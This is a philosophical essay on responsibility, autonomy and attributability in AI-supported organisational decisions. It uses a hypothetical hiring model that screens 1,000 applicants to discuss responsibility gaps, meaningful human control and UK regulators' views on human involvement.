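# The ethics of AI-supported decisions in organisations: responsibility, autonomy, virtue, rights and moral status

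## How AI enters an organisation's decisions, and five concepts for judging it

Companies, public bodies and hospitals decide every day whom to hire, who gets a loan, and which patient a doctor should see first. They increasingly use AI systems in these decisions. *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2021) quotes the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that humans set. Usually one organisation, the supplier, builds or sells the system, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own decisions.

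The ethics of AI-supported decisions concerns who should answer for them, whose judgement they reflect, and what the organisation owes the people it decides about. Stahl and colleagues studied ten organisations that use AI and found them well aware of the ethical debate, though they had adopted only a small share of the remedies proposed in the literature. Five concepts help clarify what is at stake: responsibility, autonomy, virtue, rights and moral status. Engineers debated all five long before machine learning. Applying these concepts requires first knowing what the AI system does in a given decision.

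### From describing to acting

A descriptive system supplies information or estimates, such as the chance that a patient will return to hospital within a month. A prescriptive system recommends an action, such as keeping the patient in overnight. Both are decision support systems as long as a person formally makes the decision. A system has a human in the loop if its output takes effect only after a person approves it.

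Other systems decide unless a person objects. For example, a bank's software declines a loan immediately, and the refusal stands unless a member of staff reverses it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, describes a system like this, in which the user can correct or override automatic decisions afterwards. Because the decision takes effect without review, the result is the same whether a reviewer agreed with it or never looked at it.

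An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human input. A hiring agent might write the advertisement, message possible candidates, score their replies and book the interviews. The recruiter might learn about most of this from a log.

Engineers have graded such arrangements for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences when the agent asks for them. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission. An observer can read the activity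 logs and press an emergency off switch. The paper also lists open design problems for these levels, including how to prevent approvers from disengaging and giving "meaningless approvals".

### How much organisations use it

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said that their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function. Agents are less common. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said that their organisation was scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22 per cent. These are shares of respondents, not of firms. About half of the respondents also said that AI helps them make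 better decisions, but the survey did not test the decisions.

Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* (2026) reports another survey, of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The two surveys differ in method and population, so the gap between their figures means little.

There is less evidence about hiring. The background-checking company Zinc surveyed 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals in Britain, and 37 per cent said they automate rejections entirely. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, cites the figure in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report on automated recruitment. A vendor's survey calls for some caution, though the regulator's own enquiries broadly support it.

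### A hiring case with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a company advertises one post and receives 1,000 applications. A supplier's model scores them all. A recruiter sees only the 20 highest-scoring applicants and picks five, and a manager interviews them and appoints one. Anyone at the company would probably say, in good faith, that people make the hiring decisions there.

The rejections give a different picture. Of the 999 applicants who do not get the job, the manager turns down four after meeting them, and the recruiter turns down 15 after looking at their applications. The other 980 drop out before any person has read a word they wrote. For the 20 whom the recruiter sees, the model is a decision support system. For the 980 it is automatic rejection. (The 20 also owe their place to an automatic step, but it went their way.)

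The scales described above grade a system in relation to its user, so they miss this split among the people it is used on. The level also depends on how an organisation uses the software. A model that only produces scores is descriptive, because a score is an estimate. If the organisation labels the top 20 people "recommended", the model becomes prescriptive, and if it hides everyone else, the model makes the decision. The supplier may have sold the model only for descriptive use. The ICO noted in earlier work that many suppliers had not designed or marketed their tools for making decisions, and its later enquiries suggested that employers were using them that way anyway.

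Those enquiries, which the ICO published as *Recruitment rewired* (2026), drew on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers. Most thought they were using decision support, but the ICO concluded that many were probably relying on decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", the phrase UK law uses to distinguish automated decisions from human ones. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although the manager clicks the button, the ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated.

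A use case in the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* closely resembles the invented company. Software ranks the candidates, managers interview the highest scorers, and a manager rejects the others by hand without considering every application. The ICO treats those rejections as automated and the choice after a face-to-face interview as human. Because the employers were volunteers and the exercise was not an audit, the report cannot show how common the pattern is, but its reasoning about who decides does not depend on the sample.

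The ICO does not count staff as taking part in the decision just because they chose the traits that the model rewards and set the cut-off at 20. They did this long before a particular person applied, so it cannot alter the outcome for that person. The company could argue more plausibly that cut-offs are ordinary, and that an online form which screens out people without the right to work also rejects them unread. The ICO agrees about the form, and explains in its *Key findings* that a fixed yes-or-no rule involves no evaluation of the candidate. Keeping the top 20 is different because the rule operates on a score that is itself an evaluation.

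Reading 1,000 applications at three minutes each would also take 50 hours, which the company presumably bought the model to avoid. The ICO describes a graduate scheme with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. It therefore lets employers either involve a person properly in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the software decides and add the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

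### Five concepts from engineering ethics

People have long been uneasy about handing such decisions to machines. A slide said to come from an internal IBM training course of 1979 states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that it "must never make a management decision". Its origin is uncertain. Willison's *A computer can never be held accountable* reports that the image first appeared online in 2017, that a flood later destroyed the original, and that IBM's archives could not find a copy. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that whoever makes a management decision must be accountable, meaning a fitting target of blame, praise or sanction. Even if we accept that premise, the slide does not settle the hiring case, because a manager does make the appointment. We would still need to know whether turning away 980 people is a management decision, and how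 much a person must do to count as having made it.

Engineering ethics is more useful here, because engineers have long advised clients who could not check the advice, worked on projects too large for any one of them to oversee, and answered to employers who wanted a particular answer. Specialists in operational research, who use mathematical models to advise on decisions, have argued about similar problems since the 1960s. In *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?*, Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2022) point out that clients can seldom judge the consequences of an analyst's choices, such as which measure of likelihood to use or which rule for combining votes. They still want the client to "feel owner of the advice", and they want the analyst to be able to defend each choice before a court or a hostile colleague. They apply this also to people who design software for a whole class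 of decisions, as the supplier does in the hiring case.

Responsibility concerns who should answer for an outcome, and on what grounds. In the hiring case, the question is who, if anyone, is to blame when the model ranks an excellent applicant 400th. Engineers faced the same question in 1981, when two walkways fell in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The engineers had approved a change to the steel connections without checking its strength. Two of them lost their licences, because engineers vouch for a drawing when they put their seal on it. Computing has no real counterpart to the seal. Trystan Goetze, in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), describes computing's codes of ethics as thoughtful but hard to enforce.

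Personal autonomy is a person's ability to govern their choices by values and reasons they endorse. It is largely separate from machine autonomy, a system's ability to operate without human input, which doesn't imply that the system has values of its own. At the company, personal autonomy depends on whether the recruiter still forms her own view of the 20 and whether applicants have any say in how the company sees them. Engineers knew this problem as one of professional independence. The day before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in January 1986, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against launching in the cold. A senior manager told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the manufacturer reversed its advice.

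A virtue is a settled good trait of character, such as honesty or courage. Acting on it takes practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what matters in a particular case and act well on it. For example, one can ask what a good recruiter would do with a list of 20 names, and whether she would ever look at the 21st. Professional codes list duties, but they cannot give people the courage to carry them out. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier realised that his new Citicorp tower in New York could fail in a severe storm, told the owners, and had the joints strengthened. Teachers of engineering ethics have long held him up as an example of courage, though critics object that he helped to keep the danger from the public.

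Rights are claims that others must respect even when doing so disadvantages them. A rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation or to have a person read the application, and the recruiter may have a right to refuse to work from the list. In engineering, the best-known disputes over rights were about staff who objected. While San Francisco's BART railway was being built, three engineers took their worries about its automatic train control to a member of the board. Their employer dismissed them in 1972, and engineers have argued ever since about how far a professional's right to object should go.

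A being has moral status when it counts morally for its own sake. The 1,000 applicants have it, but whether an AI system could is an open question. Professional engineering codes put the public's interests first when they required engineers to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public. Large projects then raised the question of whether other beings count too. In 1978 the US Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect an endangered fish. Its ruling applied a statute and left open whether the fish mattered for its own sake or only for people's.

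### Three assumptions that AI disturbs

Engineering ethics mostly assumed that tools play no part in judgement. A stress calculation gives a number, and the engineer judges whether the beam is safe. A hiring model's output already amounts to a judgement that one person suits the job better than another, and the recruiter sees it before she has formed a view. The assumption was never quite true, as the voting rules that Bellenguez and colleagues discuss show, but an analyst chose those rules and could explain why. Training a model on past data settles many such choices at once, and perhaps nobody has considered them individually.

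Recruiters may also not understand their AI tools well enough to catch a bad result, as users of other tools might with a rough calculation by hand. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI outscored human-written ones despite lacking obvious information, and the investigation found little or no explanation of how the scores came about. Two platforms are a small sample, and some scoring models are simple enough for a careful user to follow. But a recruiter can't calculate suitability by hand, so they may have no way of noticing a bad ranking.

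The last assumption is that a decision has an identifiable author. Binns and Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine processes with several stages, some automated and some manual. They find it unclear where in such a process the decision is made, and they warn that an early automated step can rule out outcomes before any human input. Organisations also face the problem of many hands, in which each person's contribution can be too small to carry much blame. The applicant in 21st place was sent a rejection email, but each person involved could truthfully deny having looked at her application and turned her down. The supplier's staff had never heard of her when they trained the model. Someone at the company set the cut-off at 20, perhaps because 20 names fit on a screen. The recruiter did not see her application, and the manager does not know that she applied.

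## When a person can be blamed for an AI-supported decision

Suppose the applicant the model ranked 400th was excellent, and the model scored her low because she had spent two years out of work looking after her father. Nobody set the model to penalise career breaks, but the supplier had trained it on the records of past hires, few of whom had taken one. If she finds out, she will want to know who is to blame.

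"Responsible" has two senses here. Forward-looking responsibility consists of duties that come with a role, such as a recruiter's duty to treat applicants fairly. Backward-looking responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame for what they have already done. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) connect the two by saying that once the time for carrying out a duty has passed, whoever had it becomes a candidate for praise or blame. So it matters whether anyone at the company had the job of checking the model's rejections. If no one did, we would have to ask who should have assigned it.

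### Five conditions for blame

The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel gives five conditions for fairly blaming a person. They must be able to act as a moral agent, which means they can act rightly or wrongly and answer for it. They must have helped cause the outcome, and they must have known what they were doing or been in a position to know. They must have acted freely, and what they did must have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) finds causation, knowledge and freedom in most accounts of responsibility, and explains how computers complicate each of them.

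The recruiter, the manager and the supplier's engineer who trained the model clearly have the capacity required for blame, but most philosophers would deny that the model has it.

The manager has a good defence on causation, because the applicant had been ruled out before he saw the five names he chose from. The engineer did contribute, because the model gave the applicant a low score, and so did the recruiter, who worked from the list without asking about anyone below it. Contributions like these are hard to weigh. The encyclopedia describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part. The researchers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any one person, because each failing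 might have been harmless without the others.

AI makes the most difference to the knowledge condition. The recruiter did not know that this applicant existed, let alone why the model had scored her low. Judges in several US states were in a similar position. According to the encyclopedia, they used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. But the condition also covers what a person should have known. The recruiter knew that 980 applications had gone unread and that she could not say why, which was too little to foresee this particular injustice but enough to prompt a question. The engineer should have known more, because anyone who trains a model on past hiring decisions ought to realise that it may copy the preferences behind them, and can test for this. But the engineer may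 not have known that a customer would hide everyone below 20th place.

We usually excuse people who had no real choice. The recruiter may have had two days to fill each vacancy and no access to the other 980 files, and the engineer may have had a release date to meet. Neither was coerced, and both could have told a superior about their doubts, so such pressure seems to reduce blame without removing it. The manager was probably the freest of the three, but he was the least involved in the decision.

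Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people often infer from a bad outcome that somebody must be to blame, without first establishing that anyone did wrong. The company had one job to give, and there may be dozens of excellent applicants among 1,000, so rejecting one of them is not wrong in itself. This applicant has a stronger complaint because her period of caring for a parent is weak evidence of how well she would do the job, and because nobody took reasonable care to find out whether the model counted it against her.

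Each of the three therefore has at least a partial excuse. If all the excuses were good, the applicant would have lost her chance for a bad reason, and there would be nobody she could fairly blame.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that learning machines make such cases unavoidable. He starts from the way people normally divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its user. If you use a candle in the ordinary way and burn down your house, we hold you responsible. If the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because you could not control a candle that did something candles do not do. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

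1. We can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do, and this gives control to whoever operates it within that specification.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, in ways that its makers cannot fully inspect or predict.
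4. So there is a growing class of machine actions over which neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control.
5. So we cannot justly hold anyone responsible for those actions.
6. Society cannot realistically do without such machines, because simpler programs cannot handle the tasks. It therefore has to face the gap.

Matthias's argument depends mostly on the claim about learning, which he supports with a survey of programming techniques. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and observe how it behaves. A system that uses reinforcement learning learns by trial and error, often while in use, so errors are part of the method. Matthias imagines a lift system of this kind that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer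 may be able to prove that the system will eventually approach the shortest possible waiting times, but it could not have predicted this failure.

The argument only partly applies to a hiring model. If the model stops learning before the company starts using it, the supplier can test the exact version that will score the applicants. The model may still be opaque, and Privacy International's finding that one algorithm scored identical CVs differently suggests that it may be erratic too. Matthias anticipates the reply that tests show how often a system fails. He argues that a statistic doesn't help to settle who is responsible because it doesn't guarantee against errors, but this doesn't seem to follow. A head of recruitment who knows that the model wrongly rejects one good applicant in 20 owes somebody a justification for accepting that rate, even if she doesn't know which applicants are wrongly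 rejected.

Matthias also considers having a human expert check every result and take responsibility for it. In his example, software diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas that have no experienced pathologist to check the results, and he adds that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. The company does have an expert, though, since the recruiter could spend the 50 hours and read every application. Matthias counts economic reasons among those that make supervision impossible, but a company that finds checking expensive can still do it, unlike a remote area without a pathologist. His claim that society cannot do without the machine is much weaker for hiring than for the cases he had in mind.

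### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that learning software is not their only cause. Bureaucracies and corporations could leave nobody to blame long before neural networks were in use.

They call Matthias's gap the culpability gap. It arises when AI gives people legitimate excuses for harm that they could otherwise have foreseen or prevented, as it may have done for the recruiter and the engineer. The authors worry that people who can expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, that victims are less likely to get compensation, and that public anger may fall on a scapegoat.

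Two more gaps concern what they call accountability, a duty to explain oneself. This is closer to answerability, which means being able to explain and justify a decision, and being open to demands to do so. A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other. If the manager asks the recruiter why these 20 people are on her list, she can only tell him that they scored highest. The causes are partly technical, but suppliers also keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

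A public accountability gap can affect only people with a public function, who must explain their decisions to a forum that can question and judge them. The invented company is private and has no such forum. But suppose a city council uses the same model to hire social workers. A councillor asks why so few people with career breaks get interviews, the head of personnel refers her to the supplier, and the supplier replies that its method is confidential. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace this kind of gap to a shift of discretion from officials who met the public in person to programmers and data analysts, whose work is harder to scrutinise and who often work for private contractors.

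The active responsibility gap is forward-looking. It arises when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm from AI, or recognise it but are unable or unmotivated to act on it. The engineer may believe that the job ends with accurate predictions. The recruiter may know that she should sometimes look below 20th place, but be afraid to miss her deadline.

The division matters in practice because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Software that explains its scores would help the recruiter answer the manager. But it might not have warned anyone in time, since specialists may be able to reconstruct a result only afterwards. A compensation scheme that requires no proof of fault could pay the applicant without changing how anyone works.

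### What the sceptics deny

The most direct reply to Matthias is that someone can be to blame for a particular ranking even if nobody controlled it. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame him for getting into the car. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows the blame back to an earlier choice. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks extend it from one person to several, so that the blame can fall on the people who designed, tested or approved a system rather than those who were there when it failed. In the hiring case, suppose the head of recruitment bought the model and chose the cut-off. She could have had someone spend two and a half hours reading 50 of the rejected applications, at three minutes each, and this could well have turned up strong candidates with career breaks. If she arranged no check of this kind, she was negligent, however unpredictable the model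 was.

Matthias acknowledges this reply in a footnote, where he concedes that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, however, and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. The company cannot make that defence, because it could have read the applications. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who believe in the gap, accept tracing too. They would blame a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system that kills civilians, or a car company's manager who puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road.

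They doubt that anyone can yet say what reasonable care with AI requires. They cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who argues that the usual legal assumptions about foreseeable harm may not fit systems with emergent behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an early example of the difficulty, a programmer who released one of the first computer worms and saw it spread far faster than he had expected. We would not accept that excuse today, but it is less clear that he was negligent at a time when hardly anyone had experience with worms. This kind of excuse stops being acceptable once the risk is well known. A company that buys a hiring model in 2026 can't plausibly claim that nobody had heard of models that copy old preferences. It is harder to decide whether to blame a company that tests carefully, corrects what it finds, and still wrongs someone.

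Some philosophers accept that such cases occur but question how bad they are. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society can live with this if it keeps the risks low and shares them fairly. Peter Königs has questioned whether anyone has shown responsibility gaps to be a serious problem, and John Danaher even sees some value in them, because they can spare people the burden of tragic choices. All of them can accept Matthias's reasoning about control while rejecting his view that the result threatens the moral order of society. Matthias himself is content to blame nobody and let society bear the cost when a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm.

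Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is a gap. He argues that people hold each other responsible in more varied and flexible ways than Matthias allows, so the practice can still work when an old excuse appears in a new setting. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) likewise locates the problem in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they think the comparison with bridges comes close to begging the question. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but it is disputed whether anyone can set such standards for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object to leaving the standard to experts, and note that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as medical negligence. One might add that in hiring the losses are not spread fairly.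 If the model marks applicants down for career breaks, the same people lose out at every employer that uses it, while the employers save time reading applications.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So wherever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and the definition contradicts itself. They suspect that people believe in gaps because they picture a human in the machine's place. We would certainly blame a recruiter who threw out every applicant with a career break. It does not follow that someone is equally to blame when software does the same, just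 as it would not follow if a small child shuffled the applications.

The argument depends heavily on their definition. For a responsibility gap, *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* requires only that no human controlled the event and none could have predicted it, which is not contradictory. A defender of the concept can also mean that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, although it would be better for victims and for future care if someone were responsible. Veluwenkamp, writing alone in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), would keep a narrower version of the concept and treat problems of control separately.

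Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's positive proposal is useful, whatever one thinks of the logic. They argue that the gap is one of control. An agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and there is a control gap when a machine's causal control falls short of the moral control that it should have or at least imitate. The hiring model has great power over who gets an interview, but it cannot recognise that a sick father is a poor reason for rejecting someone. The people who build, buy and regulate such systems have a duty to close the gap, for example by redesigning the model or restricting its use. If someone neglected this duty, they are indirectly to blame for the harm; otherwise, it was an accident. On this view, Matthias is right that control can be missing but wrong to conclude that nobody is then responsible. Van de Poel and Sand's *Responsibility beyond Control*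 describes a wider paradox that fits the company fairly well, in which people adopt technology to gain control but it brings risks that they can hardly control.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks there is too much responsibility in such cases, and disputes the premise that responsibility requires control and foresight. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who has taken every care but, through bad luck, kills a child. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes it to the parents to explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener calls this strict answerability. It applies to anyone who caused or helped to cause a harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. He thinks everyone who develops or uses AI should guard against certain harms,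 including discrimination by a hiring algorithm. The engineer, the recruiter and the head of recruitment would then all have to answer to the applicant.

This creates a dilemma, as Kiener admits. The applicant cannot realistically call everyone to account, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. Some philosophers would also reject the idea at the outset, because they hold people answerable only for what reflects their own judgement, and the lorry driver's accident does not. Defenders of the gap can reply more simply that there is still nobody to blame. Kiener responds that a gap requires both a lack of responsibility and a need for it, and that it is unclear why we would need blame as well once people reliably answer for harm. (If their answers reveal a fault, he is happy to blame them for it.)

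Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's concern with incentives is at least a partial answer to that challenge. Another difficulty is that Kiener accepts a short answer, such as "I did my best and the failure was beyond my control", and says that answerability is not the same as being able to explain the outcome in detail. Such an answer may be enough after a road accident, but the applicant wants to know why she was ranked 400th, and a dozen people could give her that answer without telling her why.

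### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own remedy is to design organisations so that the gaps do not arise. They build on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), who ask in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* what kind of control over such systems would avoid unreasonable risks and preserve human responsibility. The term "meaningful human control" first became common in debates about autonomous weapons. UK law uses a similar phrase, "meaningful human involvement", for a person's part in a decision about an individual. Meaningful human control instead covers everyone who designs, runs or regulates the system. It has two conditions.

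The tracking condition requires the people and the software, taken together, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If the manager values experience of caring for others but the software keeps ranking carers low, the hiring process fails to track his reasons. The software itself does not have to account for this reason, because a recruiter could meet the condition by putting the carers' applications back into consideration.

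The tracing condition shares its name with the argument about the drunk driver, but it applies before anything has gone wrong. For each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use must know what the system can and cannot do. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for that action, and be able to meet that responsibility. The company could easily fail this test even with conscientious staff, because the engineer who knows the model's limits might give little thought to the applicants, and the recruiter who cares about them might not know that the model has those limits.

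| Gap | What tracking adds | What tracing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Extends the inquiry to people further back, such as the head of recruitment | Makes sure that someone has the knowledge and ability that fair blame requires |
| Moral accountability | Shows whose reasons shaped the list | Requires the recruiter to understand the model well enough to explain her part |
| Public accountability | Shows which officials' plans shaped the result | Requires officials, and not only their suppliers, to be able to explain it |
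| Active responsibility | Helps designers and managers to see which reasons they must design for | Gives them the knowledge, opportunity and motivation to act on their duties |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate tracking with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving in automated mode. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also assign some blame to Uber, which chose to test features on a public road before they were safe, and to the state authorities, who allowed the tests because they hoped to attract technology companies.

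An organisation that meets both conditions should in principle close all four gaps. But meaningful human control is a standard for design. If a company ignores it, the standard can't be used to identify who is to blame afterwards, except to the extent that ignoring it was negligent. It also leaves open whose reasons are relevant, so a process could faithfully track a bad reason, such as a manager's dislike of career breaks.

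### What a signature adds

Matthias wrote about machines that act without supervision, whereas with a decision support system a person signs off on the decision. The manager who signs the appointment has met the five finalists and could have chosen any of them. If he turned one down because of her accent, he is to blame, whatever score the model gave her. The same is true of the recruiter and the 15 people she turned down, provided that she really read their applications. There is no real culpability gap for these decisions.

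People who have their own evidence may still defer to a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which carried the automated Aegis defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. They did not dispute the cruiser's identification, because their captains thought Aegis gave the cruiser's crew information they lacked. Someone who has good evidence against a machine's conclusion and keeps quiet has a weaker excuse than someone who had no evidence.

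Suppose the company also has the recruiter sign a statement that she approves the other 980 rejections. The signature gives her a larger causal role, since the emails aren't sent until she signs, but she still knows no more about the applicant ranked 400th. If she could have asked for a sample of the files but didn't, we can blame her for signing without checking. If the company gave her two minutes and no access to the files, she is closer to a scapegoat, and most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the step.

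A person can also take on responsibility by signing. Kiener's earlier *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system causes, either before or after it happens. A recruiter who signs on those terms, freely and knowing what she accepts, eases the dilemma about whom to single out, because she has volunteered. The applicant then knows whom to write to, but may still not learn why the model ranked her 400th, because the recruiter doesn't know either.

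## Whose judgement the decision expresses

The applicant ranked 400th has a complaint because something went wrong. Most of the company's choices will be defensible, but we can still ask whose they are. If the recruiter picks the five applicants at the top of her list and all five are good, nobody needs blaming, but it may be unclear whether she preferred those five or just passed on the model's ranking.

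### Accountability, answerability and attributability

In 1996, the philosopher Gary Watson separated the question of whose judgement a decision expresses from the question of blame. Blame belongs to accountability, which requires knowledge and control. Attributability connects a decision with the values of the person who makes it. For example, a lenient judge's sentences show what she cares about. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, treats answerability, or having to explain and justify a decision, as a further kind of responsibility. According to a review of his 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability is about a person's character, answerability about their judgement, and accountability about their regard for others.

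Attributability, accountability and answerability can fall on different people. Suppose a company's founder, now retired, valued loyalty and had the supplier deduct points from applicants who often changed jobs, a debatable but reasonable preference. The company tells the recruiter to look out for people who moved for good reasons and to read their applications herself. She skips this check once, and an excellent applicant whose last two employers went bankrupt gets a rejection email. The rejection is attributable to the founder because it expresses his idea of loyalty. The recruiter doesn't share that idea, but she is accountable because she skipped the check. When the applicant complains, the head of recruitment has to answer the complaint, and can do so because she knows about the deduction and can defend it by the cost of replacing people who leave.

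In Recruiting News Network's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI Generated Decisions*, researchers describe a similar case at a large German bank, which they followed from 2019 to 2025. An AI system fully automated loan approvals, and the loan officers could not override it. The researchers found that employees who have to explain an AI system's decisions sometimes reinterpret or hide them to protect their own credibility. A customer could then easily mistake the system's decision for the officer's.

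Replying to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of responsibility, not one of three. She thinks accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. One of Shoemaker's examples is a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. He thinks her caring reflects on her even though she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith answers that it rests on their shared history, and that a mother who gave the boy up at birth would presumably not feel it. This dispute matters less in hiring, because both accept that people are answerable only for what reflects their own evaluative judgements. If the order of the list reflects none of the recruiter's evaluative judgements, then on Smith's view she isn't answerable for the order, though she is answerable for relying on it, so much the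 same problem remains.

### Zeiser's attributability gap

Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that decision support can cause this problem even when it works well. He imagines a recruiter, Susan, with one job to offer and many applicants. Susan wants a diverse staff and a balance of men and women, but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes signs of a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. If she read every application herself, her choice would reflect these preferences and would be her own, even though she makes it for her company. To save time, she uses software that ranks the applicants and recommends some. She understands the software well in general, but she can't tell how it weighs experience against education or what it does with her commitment to diversity.

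For Zeiser, a decision belongs to a person when it reflects her value judgements. An AI system's recommendation also depends on value judgements, about the aim, the acceptable means and how much each drawback matters. Susan, who uses such a system, hasn't endorsed these judgements because she doesn't know what they are. If they significantly affect the outcome and she follows the recommendation, the decision is less hers. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It can arise even when the system's information is all correct and the person it recommends does the job well. The gap also remains if Susan happens to share the values behind the recommendation, because Zeiser thinks she must have some insight into what they are.

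The company's recruiter is in Susan's position when she chooses five people from 20. If she reads all 20 applications and ranks them herself, the choice is largely hers, although she did not choose the 20. If she takes the model's top five, very little of the choice is hers. The manager compares five people he has met, so his choice among them is his own, but the model has narrowed his options. If it favours long experience, he will never find out whether he would have preferred a promising beginner to all five.

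### What the weights decide

Suppose the model scores applicants from 0 to 10 on experience and on teamwork, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. Ruth gets 9 for experience and 5 for teamwork. Daniel gets 6 and 8.

| Weight on experience | Weight on teamwork | Ruth | Daniel | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 + 1.5 = 7.8 | 4.2 + 2.4 = 6.6 | Ruth |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.6 + 3.0 = 6.6 | 2.4 + 4.8 = 7.2 | Daniel |

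Nothing about Ruth or Daniel changes between the two rows. If *w* is the weight on experience and 1 − *w* the weight on teamwork, Ruth leads by 6*w* − 3 points. They tie when *w* is 0.5, and anyone who gives experience more weight than that will prefer Ruth. Both rankings are free of error, and the only difference between them is the value placed on experience.

The supplier's weights depend on somebody's view of what success in the job is, even if the supplier replies that they are a matter of fact because its software works out which ones best predict success. Success could mean high sales, staying for three years, or getting on with colleagues, and each definition would probably produce different weights. When a model is trained on past hires, as the company's is, success in effect means resembling the people earlier managers chose, so the weights reflect whatever those managers valued.

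*Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) discusses a "digital tumour board" with the same feature. It is a neural network, trained on doctors' past decisions about breast cancer, that scores treatments such as surgery and radiation by how probable each decision is and lists similar past cases. A doctor can infer from a high score for surgery that her colleagues tended to choose it, but not whether they wanted above all to lengthen life or to spare patients a long treatment. Zeiser thinks the doctor would need to know this kind of thing to endorse the recommendation.

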